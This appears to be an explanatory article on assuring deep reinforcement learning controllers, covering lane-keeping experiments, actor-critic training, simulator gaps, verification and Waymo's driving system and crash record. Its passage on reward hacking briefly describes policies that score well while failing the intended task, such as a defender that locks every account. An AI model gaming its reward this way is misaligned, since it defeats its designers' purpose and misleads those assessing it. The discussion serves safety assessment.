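# Deep reinforcement learning in driving, fusion control and cyber defence: what is deployed and what has been assured

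## How a deep reinforcement learning controller is made, and what it means to assure one

Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that maximise a numerical reward over time. The trained network, called a policy, maps observations to actions. DRL became widely known through games such as Go and chess. Engineers have since applied it to road vehicles, computer networks under attack, and tokamaks, the ring-shaped magnetic devices in which fusion researchers confine hot plasma. A wrong action in these systems has consequences outside the training computer, so someone has to decide whether a policy is fit to act, and on what evidence. Assurance means producing that evidence and arguing from it.

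### The decision process

The usual mathematical model of the task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

For example, *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) formulates lane keeping as an MDP and describes training a real car to do it. The car, a small electric two-seater, drove on a 250 m stretch of private road. The state consisted of one forward camera image, the measured speed and the steering angle. Each action combined a steering command between −1 and 1 with a target speed. The car's mechanics determined the transitions, so nobody had to write them down. The reward was forward speed, and an episode (one attempt at the task) ended when the safety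 driver took control.

The policy π should make the expected discounted return as large as possible:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E is the average over everything random in the car, the road and the policy. The discount factor γ keeps the sum finite and gives more weight to early rewards. In an example from Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 with γ = 0.99 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends at the next step, which gives the policy an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kendall's team used γ = 0.9, which gives a horizon of about ten steps, enough for staying between two lines but far too short for a task in which an action causes trouble several minutes later.

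"Markov" means that the next state and reward are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Real sensors seldom capture the complete state. A single camera frame does not show ice under the snow or a cyclist behind a van. The partially observed version of the model (POMDP) therefore adds a set of observations and a function that produces them from the hidden state. In principle, the policy should then act on a belief, a probability distribution over states that it updates from the history of observations and actions. Computing the exact belief and the best policy for it is intractable in all but small problems, so designers instead use a recurrent network, which has a memory, or a short vector of features. The lane-keeping experiment used no memory and treated the latest observation as the state. In one version, the camera image in that observation was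 reduced to a short vector.

The assumption holds much less well in network defence, where an attacker may already have stolen credentials that no sensor reports. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) make this point in *SoK*, a review of 66 papers on DRL in cybersecurity, and report that only 27 of the papers specified their decision process completely. The omissions matter because two teams that both reward detection and penalise false alarms, but in different proportions, can end up with very different defenders.

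### How an actor-critic method improves a policy

A new policy has random weights, so its steering is arbitrary at first. Actor-critic methods improve the policy, called the actor, with the help of a second network, called the critic. The critic estimates V(s), the expected return from following the current policy from state s onward. In the lane-keeping task, V(s) is roughly a forecast of how far the car will travel before someone has to intervene, with the next few metres counting most.

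At each step the actor picks a steering command, with some randomness so that it tries alternatives. The car moves, and the learning program records the reward r and the new state s′. It then compares what happened with the critic's forecast:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

In an example with invented numbers, the car has drifted towards the left-hand line, and the critic values this state at 5. The actor steers slightly right, collects a reward of 1 and reaches a state worth 6. With γ = 0.9, δ is 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 1.4, so the action turned out better than the critic had predicted. If the actor had steered left and forced the safety driver to take the wheel, the episode would have ended, the next state would have been worth 0, and δ would have been 1 − 5 = −4.

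Both networks learn from this one number. With w for the critic's weights, θ for the actor's, and η for the size of each adjustment, the updates are

w ← w + η_w δ ∇V(s) and θ ← θ + η_θ γᵗ δ ∇log π(a|s)

The critic shifts its forecast towards what happened. The actor makes the action more probable in that state if δ was positive and less probable if it was negative. Over many repetitions, these corrections produce a policy that steers back to the centre of the lane without being given a definition of a lane.

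Practical methods vary this scheme. The popular proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how much an update can improve the training objective by changing an action's probability, so that one unlucky batch of data cannot ruin a working policy. Kendall and colleagues used deep deterministic policy gradients. In that method, the critic scores each combination of state and action, the actor outputs a single definite command, and training shifts the command in the direction that raises the critic's score. They added random noise to the commands during training for exploration.

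The best version, which first compressed the camera image with another small network, learned the road in 11 episodes and 15 minutes. It then drove the 250 m without an intervention. A car that drove straight at constant speed needed 11 interventions over the same distance. The system learned quickly, but the conditions were mild. An episode ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h, and a person sat ready to brake.

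### Simulators, and what changes outside them

Even that experiment relied on a simulator, which the team used to find workable settings before testing on the car. Most DRL projects do nearly all of their training in simulation, because learning by trial and error involves many errors. In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (2021), a policy collided 30 times while it learned to follow the vehicle ahead; a second copy, trained with hard limits on its actions, did not collide at all. No fleet operator would accept 30 collisions on a public road, nor would a tokamak operator accept the equivalent. Modern simulators also run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors, faster than real time, and can repeat a situation exactly.

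The price is that the policy learns the simulator. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two things that people often run together. One is the difference between the simulated and the real system, in how states follow one another and in what the sensors report; this is the simulator gap. The other is the difference in how well a given policy does in each:

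performance gap = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

Simulators differ from real machines in many ways. They treat flexible parts as rigid, simplify friction and contact, and usually leave out joint wear and the drop in battery voltage under load. Even when the differences are large, a policy can perform well on the real machine if it tolerates them, so many designers randomly vary friction, mass and delay during training.

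A less obvious problem is that training rewards any behaviour that scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that does so only because of the simulator's errors. The resulting policy can perform very well in simulation but poorly on the real machine. A good simulator score is therefore weaker evidence for a trained policy than for a controller designed without reference to the simulator's quirks.

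Distribution shift is any change between the situations seen in training or testing and those met in use. The simulator gap is one cause, but there are others. A policy trained in a perfect simulator of Californian streets would still be unprepared for Norwegian ones, and in network defence the attackers change their methods in response to changes in the defender. The policy itself is also a cause, because it shapes the states it encounters, a point Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) stress in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. A slight steering error puts the car in a position that was rare in training, where the next error is likely to be larger. Small errors that are harmless on their own can compound until the car leaves its lane.

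### What an engineer can know about a classical controller

Control theory describes the same loop in different terms. The car is the plant, the policy is the controller, and costs replace rewards. Control theory and deep reinforcement learning differ in what an engineer can work out on paper.

Let y be the car's distance from the centre of the lane, ψ the small angle between the car and the lane, and v the speed, so that y changes at the rate vψ. A textbook controller commands a turning rate of −k₁y − k₂ψ, where k₁ and k₂ are two numbers that the engineer picks. Putting these together gives

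y″ + k₂y′ + vk₁y = 0

which is the equation of a damped spring. It follows that the car returns to the centre for any positive k₁ and k₂, and that it starts to weave on the way back once v exceeds k₂²/(4k₁). With k₁ = 0.02 and k₂ = 1, in metres and seconds, that speed is 12.5 m/s, or 45 km/h. If the engineer adds a delay between camera and steering, standard methods yield a stability margin: how much further delay or gain the loop can take before the weaving grows instead of dying away. All of this holds only for the model of the car, and the model may be wrong. But the margin is a figure for how wrong it can be.

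A trained policy has no single parameter like k₁ to inspect, because its response to a drift depends on all the weights of a network. An engineer can approximate the network with a linear function around one operating point and compute a margin there, but the result holds only near that point. When the input is a camera image, the calculation also needs a model of how the image changes as the car moves. Checking exactly whether a network can choose an unsafe action anywhere in a given region of inputs is NP-hard, and the time known exact methods take can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

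There is also no written specification to check the policy against. The closest things to one are the reward and the situations that training happened to include. A reward is a poor substitute because a policy can score well on it and still fail at the task its designers meant, a pattern called reward hacking. Kendall and colleagues noticed that a car rewarded for distance between infractions might learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain. McFadden and colleagues give the example of a network defender that locks every account, which can score very well but is useless.

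If developers freeze a controller's weights before release, the same input can give the same output every time. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, raise the common concern that a learning program may decide differently tomorrow from the way it decides today, which undermines safety methods that presuppose predictable software. This concern applies to systems that go on learning in service but not to frozen ones, where the remaining difficulty is that nobody wrote down what the output should be.

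### Verification, validation, security testing and the safety case

Verifying a system means checking it against a stated requirement, which for a policy must be in a form that a computer can test. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. For every sensor reading within a given distance of the nominal one, the network must never rank "forward" above both "left" and "right". A proof of this requirement covers infinitely many readings, which testing cannot do, but it covers only a single decision. Proving that no sequence of decisions ends in a collision also requires a model of the surroundings and takes far more computation.

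Validating a system means checking that it suits its real use within its operating domain, which is the range of roads, weather, plasma states or network types where it is allowed to run. A lane-keeping system may pass verification by meeting every listed requirement but fail validation because the requirements didn't cover roadworks.

Security testers look for failures that an adversary can cause deliberately. Their findings cannot be inferred from the other kinds of evidence. For example, a sticker on the road that misleads the camera may be so improbable that random testing would never produce it, but someone who knows of the weakness can place one every day.

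A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from hazards, which are potential sources of harm. Bragg and Habli give the example of a canister of high-pressure gas, where the pressure is the hazard, a rupture is the accident, and a stronger wall or a release valve lowers the risk. Their top-level claim for a learning system is that it is "acceptably safe", and they insist on first defining the system, its environment and what counts as acceptable. A proof about the network and a log of test drives support that claim lower in the argument, as do any monitors or backup controllers that limit the damage when the policy errs.

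### Three levels of use

How much assurance a policy needs, and how much it can have, depends on where it runs. Some policies run in commercial products, where their ordinary operation affects customers and bystanders. Others, such as the one in the lane-keeping car, control real equipment in supervised experiments for limited periods, with people or protective systems ready to stop the run. Many have run only in simulators, such as the simulated company network of 13 machines that McFadden and colleagues used for their defence experiments, or in test ranges, such as a cyber range, which is a network of real or virtual machines for attack and defence exercises.

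The level of deployment limits which failures can appear in the record. Years of success in a simulator cannot reveal an error in the simulator itself. In supervised experiments, the supervisor steps in early, so observers see the intervention but have to guess whether an accident would have followed. Commercial use produces the most relevant data, but it puts other people at risk. Each level also applies only to a particular policy in a particular role. For example, selling rides in a car does not show that every learned component in it would be safe without the rest of the system.

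### What a run without failures proves

Test reports often state that a controller completed all its trials. Suppose there were n trials, each with the same probability p of failure, and that the outcome of one has no bearing on another. The probability of seeing no failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

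Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three.

For 20 clean trials, the exact bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%, where the short formula gives 15%. A controller that fails on average once in eight attempts would have about a 7% chance of passing all 20. For 1,000 clean trials, both formulas give 0.3%. If the lane-keeping car's clean pass over its 250 m road counts as one trial, the bound is 95%, so the pass is almost no evidence of reliability. For large n, a single failure raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

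A controller's clean record also means little unless someone looked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking, whenever a trial reports no harm, how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, and how many patients the investigators followed and for how long. The same questions apply to controllers.

Independence is the assumption most easily violated. Rerunning a deterministic simulator from the same starting point a thousand times yields only one trial. Suppose that 1,000 test drives come from 50 afternoons, with 20 drives in each, and that all the drives in an afternoon succeed or fail together because they share the weather and the route. Then n is 50, and the bound is 5.8% instead of 0.3%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts that successive miles of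 automated driving are independent. One counterintuitive result is that, under some prior assumptions, a few isolated failures allow confidence in a reliability claim to approach certainty as the miles accumulate. The likely reason is that isolated failures are evidence that failures do not come in clusters, and a perfect record contains no such evidence.

The trials must also resemble the conditions of use. A thousand simulator runs without a failure bound the failure rate in that simulator, and the bound applies to the road only as far as the simulator gap and distribution shift allow. Finally, the trials must test the same controller that will be used. To support a claim of at most one failure per million miles, a developer needs about three million miles without a failure, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that these miles count only if the car drove them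 with the same version of the software. Past reliability trends may support some confidence in a new version, but it still needs its own road testing, and developers who retrain a policy every few weeks may never drive enough miles with any one version.

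## Waymo's driving software: reinforcement learning in a commercial driverless service

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, sells rides in cars with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles this way, and Waymo estimates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The company says it uses reinforcement learning to train its driving software. It has published much more about the research behind that software than about the version now in its cars.

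The main account of the current system is Waymo's December 2025 post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. It describes the architecture but gives no test results for the individual parts. Jones reports in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (2025) that a spokesperson said the company wanted to show AI specialists how its technology differs from its competitors', and denied that the post was prompted by bad press over fatal accidents involving pets.

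### A foundation model with three uses

The system is centred on the Waymo Foundation Model, a large neural network that turns sensor data into predictions about a traffic scene. Two encoders take in the data. The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar readings over time and supports fast reactions. The other encoder, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and tuned on driving data, interprets unusual scenes. In Waymo's example, it can prompt the car to turn round or take another route when a vehicle is burning ahead, even if the lane beside it is free. Both encoders feed a World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, produces maps, and generates trajectories for the car and signals for checking them.

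The model's parts exchange embeddings, long lists of numbers that a person cannot read, so that training can adjust them all together. The model also explicitly outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout. This matters for safety because a program can use these outputs to calculate whether a path comes too close to a pedestrian, which it could not do if the network went straight from pixels to steering.

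Waymo adapts the foundation model to three jobs. The Driver chooses the car's actions, the Simulator generates the traffic in which the Driver trains, and the Critic looks for poor driving on the road and in simulation. Waymo's Critic grades behaviour, unlike the critic network in an actor-critic method, which forecasts returns. The adapted models, called teachers, are too large to run in a car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo distils each one, training a smaller student model to reproduce what the teacher does. Passengers ride with the student Driver. The teacher's good test results may not hold for the student, since a small network may depart from a large one in rare situations where it had few examples to copy.

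### Why copying human drivers falls short

Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, trains a Driver to copy people. A network receives recorded situations and learns to give the human driver's action a high probability. This needs no reward, and recordings are plentiful, but Waymo's researchers discovered its limits early. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found in *ChauffeurNet* that 30 million examples were not enough for complex driving, even with separate systems handling perception and the final control of the car.

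One reason is that small errors compound. Suppose a policy has probability ε of making its first mistake at each step of a T-step drive, and that this mistake puts it in a situation no human driver recorded, so it keeps making mistakes until the drive ends. For small εT, the expected number of bad steps is about εT²/2, compared with εT for a policy that recovers at once. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the first policy averages about 50 bad steps and the second 0.1. Recordings of competent drivers contain few recoveries to learn from, because competent drivers seldom drift out of position.

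Dangerous moments are also rare in the recordings, so they hardly affect the average error that training minimises. And the imitation objective does not account for consequences, so a 20 cm deviation gets the same penalty on an empty road as beside a pedestrian.

A network can also learn to rely on the wrong cue. *DriveMLP* (2026) reports that *Diffusion Planner*, an imitation-trained system, lost nearly 10 percentage points in simulated driving when it received extra information about its own car's state. A plausible explanation is that a braking car usually keeps braking, so the network can predict the human driver's next action from the car's state without learning why the driver was braking.

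Bansal and colleagues responded by distorting the recorded drives so that some ended in collisions or off the road, and by adding penalties for those outcomes. These penalties are close to a reward in reinforcement learning. The resulting model drove a real car.

### Adding a reward

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined the two objectives outright. This is now history, and Waymo has not said how much of the method survives in its present Driver, but it is the company's most detailed published account of what a reward adds. The policy π maximises

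E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] + λ E[ log π(a|s) ]

The first term is the usual discounted return. The second, averaged over recorded human driving, increases with the probability the policy assigns to the human's actions, and λ sets its weight. Both terms guide the policy where recordings are plentiful, but only the reward guides it in unfamiliar situations.

Because imitation supplied the general manner of driving, the reward could be simple. It was the sum of

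R_collision = min(d − 1, 0) and R_off-road = clip(−1 − e, −2, 0)

Here d is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, e is the distance to the road edge (negative while the car is on the road), and "clip" keeps the value between −2 and 0. A car 0.4 m from a parked van and 0.5 m inside the road edge would get −0.6 for the van and −0.5 for the edge, a total of −1.1. A car more than 1 m from the nearest vehicle and more than 1 m inside the road edge would get 0.

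The team used over 100,000 miles of recordings from San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate classifier estimated how likely one of Waymo's planners was to crash, or nearly crash, if it drove each segment again. The policies below were all trained on the 10% of segments where this estimate was highest. A failure is any collision or departure from the road.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, full test set | Distance covered relative to the human driver |
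|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation by practice in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined method failed 38% less often than the better of the two imitation methods. On the full test set, it had no advantage over that method and covered less ground. The reward did not include progress, so hesitant driving was not penalised. Adding a small progress term got the car considerably further without a large loss of safety, but a large progress term made the results worse. The policy trained on reward alone swerved and accelerated abruptly, which suggests that the designers had relied on imitation for much of ordinary driving.

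The other vehicles in these tests followed their recorded paths whatever the policy did. If the policy braked where the human driver had not, the car behind could run into its vehicle. The team sorted a sample of failures by hand. Collisions of this general kind made up 15 of the combined policy's 40 failures, compared with 6 of 40 for imitation by practice. The simulator may therefore have caused some of the measured failures.

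### Training the simulated traffic

The remedy is traffic that reacts. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, first trained a network by imitation to predict the movements of everyone in a scene, using 486,000 recorded scenes. They then let it run each scene forward for eight seconds and gave every simulated road user, at each step, the reward

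r = −‖position − recorded position‖ − λ · collision

where "collision" is 1 if the road user's outline overlaps someone else's and 0 otherwise. The training step resembled the actor update in an actor-critic method, with the whole return, normalised across the batch, in place of the error δ.

On a public Waymo benchmark that scores how well simulated traffic matches recorded traffic, the larger model's collision score rose from 0.673 to 0.877. A smaller model scored 0.544 before this training, 0.834 after training with no collision penalty, and 0.863 with the penalty weighted at λ = 2. About nine tenths of the smaller model's improvement therefore came from training on its own predictions and being pulled back towards the recorded paths. Raising λ to 10 lowered the score to 0.831, probably because collisions are a sparse and noisy signal.

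For assurance, it matters more whether a better traffic model leads to better judgements about planners. Peng and colleagues ranked 64 planners using each traffic model and compared the rankings with a reference. For the larger model, the rank correlation rose only from 0.845 to 0.866. The reference ranking came from replayed recordings, because nobody knew how the planners would perform on real roads. The experiment therefore shows slightly better agreement between two simulators, but not which one better predicts performance on real roads.

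### The inner and outer loops

In the current system, the Driver practises by reinforcement learning in what Waymo calls an inner loop, which the Simulator and the Critic power.

In the outer loop, the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's driverless miles, and Waymo generates better alternatives for those events as training data. Waymo tests the improved Driver in the Simulator, where the Critic checks that the fault is gone, and releases it only after a safety review. On this account, the Driver learns between releases, not while it carries passengers.

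Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of people driving, but it now has far more miles of driverless driving. Recordings of those miles help with compounding errors because they contain the situations the software itself gets into. The shift also means more of the training material depends on Waymo's own models, which flag the errors and help verify the corrections.

### The onboard validation layer

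In Waymo's cars, a separate onboard layer checks every trajectory that the Driver's network proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer independent and describes it as a "hard backstop" against paths that break a limit or risk a collision.

The layer compares trajectories with physical constraints and traffic laws, but Waymo also calls it "AI-based" and says that it incorporates techniques such as reinforcement learning. It is therefore more than a short list of hand-written rules, which matters for verification. For example, a hypothetical car travelling at 15 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 15²/(2 × 6), or about 19 m, to stop. Engineers can check, almost line by line, a program that rejects any path with less room than that. A learned component could judge subtler matters, such as whether a cyclist is about to swerve, but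 it would need its own evidence, much as the Driver does. Waymo has not explained in either post how the work is divided between fixed limits and learned judgement, or what the car does after the layer rejects a path.

### Testing in generated worlds

In February 2026 Waymo announced a world model, a network that generates a scene and continues it in response to the car's actions. Most driving simulators are trained only on data recorded by a company's own cars, but Waymo's model builds on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. It produces both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can control the car's actions, the layout of the scene and, through written prompts, the weather or the time of day. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant and a drive out of a fire. The model can also rerun a recorded drive along a different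 route, or convert an ordinary dashcam video into the sensor data that a Waymo car would have received.

Such scenes help engineers find faults. If the Driver responds badly to a generated elephant, an engineer can judge whether the scene was plausible and correct the Driver. Engineers can also run two software versions through the same event, or check whether a car that yielded could safely have gone first.

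A pass is weaker evidence. If the fleet has never encountered an event, there is no recording to check the generated lidar points against, so errors in them could go unnoticed. Generated scenes also don't show how often the event occurs. Even a thousand passes in simulated tornadoes can't improve an estimate of crashes per million miles without separate data on how often tornadoes occur.

Developers can measure a simulation's realism where a real recording exists. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) replayed the recorded human trajectory in a generative world model, and the trajectory completed all 90 test events. The paper also compared a planner's output on the real and generated images. The endpoints of its four-second plans differed by a median of 0.15 m, and its decision to go or stop was the same in 99.0% of frames. By the rule of three, the simulation could still cause a failure in up to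 about 3% of cases, even with no failures in 90 events.

Waymo's announcement contained no figures of this kind. The company told the news site Axios that its world model had achieved the highest realism to date on internal benchmarks, while its competitor Waabi claimed a realism score of 99.7% by its own method. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the robotics professor Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, objected to using simulated data both to build world models and to validate them. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a test with a related weakness. The developers trained a driving policy in a world model, then tested it on 1,000 new scenes in a closed-loop simulation built with the same world model. Using new scenes guards against memorised answers, but it does not expose mistakes in the world model, because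 training and testing both rely on that model.

### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders cannot tell from Waymo's two posts how much of the Driver's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. The inner loop could account for most of its skill in traffic, or it could be a final adjustment to a policy that mainly imitates. Comparing results with and without the reward, as Lu and colleagues did, would answer this, but Waymo has published no such comparison for the released software.

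The reward is also unknown. Waymo says the Critic checks for safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth turns and comfortable braking, but does not say which of these enter the reward or with what weights. In both research papers, changing the weights visibly affected the driving.

Waymo also has not said how often the validation layer intervenes. If it rejects a dangerous path every hundred miles, the fleet's safety depends heavily on the layer, and a fault there would be serious. If it does so once in a million miles, safety depends more on the Driver, but there is little evidence from the road that the layer works.

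The most serious doubt arises because the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all come from the same foundation model. If that model misrepresents some kind of object, the Simulator may generate it wrongly, the Driver may learn the wrong response, and the Critic may miss the error. The validation layer could have the same weakness, because the World Decoder supplies signals for trajectory validation. *AXE* (2026), a research entry in a simulated driving challenge, reports this problem in its own system. Its safety filter relies on the planner's view of the road, so the filter can also miss an object that the planner fails to detect.

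An example with invented numbers shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose the Driver proposes a dangerous path in one difficult situation out of 1,000, and the layer misses one dangerous path in 100. If their errors are independent, a dangerous path gets past the layer in one difficult situation out of 100,000. If instead a tenth of the dangerous paths come from a perception error that the layer shares, and the layer misses all of these and still misses one in 100 of the rest, the rate is 0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about one in 9,200. That is about eleven times as high.

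Models with a common origin do not necessarily make the same errors. Waymo adapts the three models to different tasks, and a Critic reviewing a recording can, in principle, use what happened next, which the Driver could not know. Using three types of sensor reduces the chance that all of them miss an object. Waymo also collects complaints and comments from riders and local communities, and collisions on real roads provide evidence whether or not any model predicted them. Waymo acknowledges that without a discerning Critic the Driver risks "grading its own homework". These points weaken the objection, but they do not show how much the models' errors overlap. One way to measure the overlap would be to delete objects from the Driver's perception and count how often the validation layer still rejects the resulting path.

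### The release decision

Waymo has published the release procedure it uses to assess the finished system, however that system learned to drive. The company says in *Safe to Deploy* (2025) that it applies the procedure before safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new vehicle types. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria. Several concern processes such as hazard analysis, cybersecurity and the handling of software bugs, while others concern driving, including compliance with traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and cars that stop where they should not.

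To test collision avoidance, the evaluators compare how the software responds to conflicts caused by other road users with a reference for human behaviour. One reference Waymo uses is a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. To predict collision risk, the evaluators combine real collisions and near misses with simulations of how events could have turned out. They then compare the estimated collision rates per million miles at each level of severity with a human benchmark.

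Specialists responsible for each method report to a steering committee of senior managers, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. The board can approve a release with limits, such as a gradual introduction across the fleet, a cap on mileage or restrictions on the conditions in which the cars drive. A mileage cap limits the expected harm if the safety predictions are wrong. If a release had one serious crash per million miles, a cap of one million miles would keep the expected number of serious crashes to one.

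Each new version starts with few road miles, so the evaluators combine tests of it with road data from earlier versions that they consider still relevant. This is reasonable if the update was narrow. But a retrained network can change its behaviour in situations that nobody meant to alter, so the evaluation depends heavily on their judgement of which data are still relevant.

The procedure best answers the complaint that the reward is secret. If the finished car demonstrably drives well enough, outsiders have less need to know what produced its behaviour. The procedure answers the shared-model objection less well, because some of the predictions depend on simulation. Closed-course tests, public-road tests and monitoring after release provide evidence from outside the model, though monitoring does so only after passengers and bystanders have been exposed to the car.

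Outsiders also cannot verify that a particular release passed. Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, and they write that the criteria are not meant to be sufficient without supporting processes that the paper does not describe. Waymo separates the team that writes the safety case from those who run the evaluations and adds a further independent reviewer, but they all work inside the company. Approval is evidently not a formality, since Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked entire deployments in the past.

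### Disclosures by other developers

Pony.ai, which also operates driverless taxis, makes similar claims. In *The Evolution of Pony.ai's World Model*, the company says that it has been building a reinforcement learning system since 2020, that the system is in production, and that its reward is learned. It argues that recordings of human drivers lose their value once the software drives differently from people, because other road users then react differently. It also warns that a policy trained in an inaccurate world model can learn the wrong behaviour and drive worse than one trained by imitation.

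Pony.ai gives more detail than Waymo's two posts about what happens when the main computer fails. It says a redundant system on a separate processor can carry on driving and pull over. That protects against a broken computer, but it would help against a bad driving policy only if the second system made different mistakes, and the company does not discuss whether it does.

*Pony.ai at WAIC 2026* (2026) covers a later addition, a differentiable world model. Ordinary reinforcement learning measures how well an action turned out, and a differentiable model can also be used to calculate how a slight change in the action would have changed the result. Pony.ai claims that this makes training about ten times as efficient, but gives no measurements. The company also wants its software to identify its own weaknesses and show engineers what data to collect, which will help only with weaknesses the software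 can detect.

*X-World 1.6* (2026), which describes another driving world model, reports that its training workflow has run from end to end and that in-house road testers noticed better driving, but it withholds the quantitative road results and training details. Academic work is more open. *CLEAR* (2026) gives the reward formula and computing set-up for a policy refined on 100 million samples, using 64 parallel copies of the public driving simulator CARLA for about six days. Other researchers can examine that experiment in a way that they cannot examine Waymo's, but its benchmark results come from a simulator, not from driving on public roads.

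## Crash records, defect investigations and approval rules for driverless cars

Outsiders cannot examine how Waymo trained its Driver, but they can count the crashes of the cars the Driver controls. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required operators of automated cars to report crashes under its Standing General Order. The order does not require them to report mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so researchers can calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

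### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21, a difference of 95%. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

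These figures imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and 3 serious crashes instead of 58. If crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, the 95% interval for the reduction is 79% to 85% for injury crashes and 85% to 99% for serious ones. These intervals don't account for any error in the human rate.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
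|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of the remaining crashes, and other drivers probably cause most of them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify the crash reports of every US operator. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. If driverless cars braked abruptly, they would be hit from behind more often and the ratio would make them look safer than they are, but Jang found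 no sign of this in the data.

Waymo's own researchers developed the method and published it in three peer-reviewed papers, the latest covering 56.7 million miles. In its regular updates, the company applies the same method to new data without new peer review, but it publishes the data so others can repeat the calculation.

The main independent check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Its researchers read the federal reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human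 rate. The overall reduction in injury crashes was 81%, very close to Waymo's figure.

### How the human benchmark is built, and what could bias it

To build the benchmark, Waymo takes police crash records and official estimates of miles driven for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose people crash twice per million miles in the suburbs and six times downtown, and do three quarters of their driving in the suburbs and the rest downtown. Their average is 3 crashes per million miles, but if Waymo does three quarters of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, the fair benchmark is 5.

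The benchmark must also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because when two human drivers collide, the total mileage includes the miles driven by both. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the lower figure would make Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers look about 1.7 times as high as it is.

Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, and raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo concedes that it may not fit its cities. The company does not correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its cars compare less favourably with human drivers on those measures.

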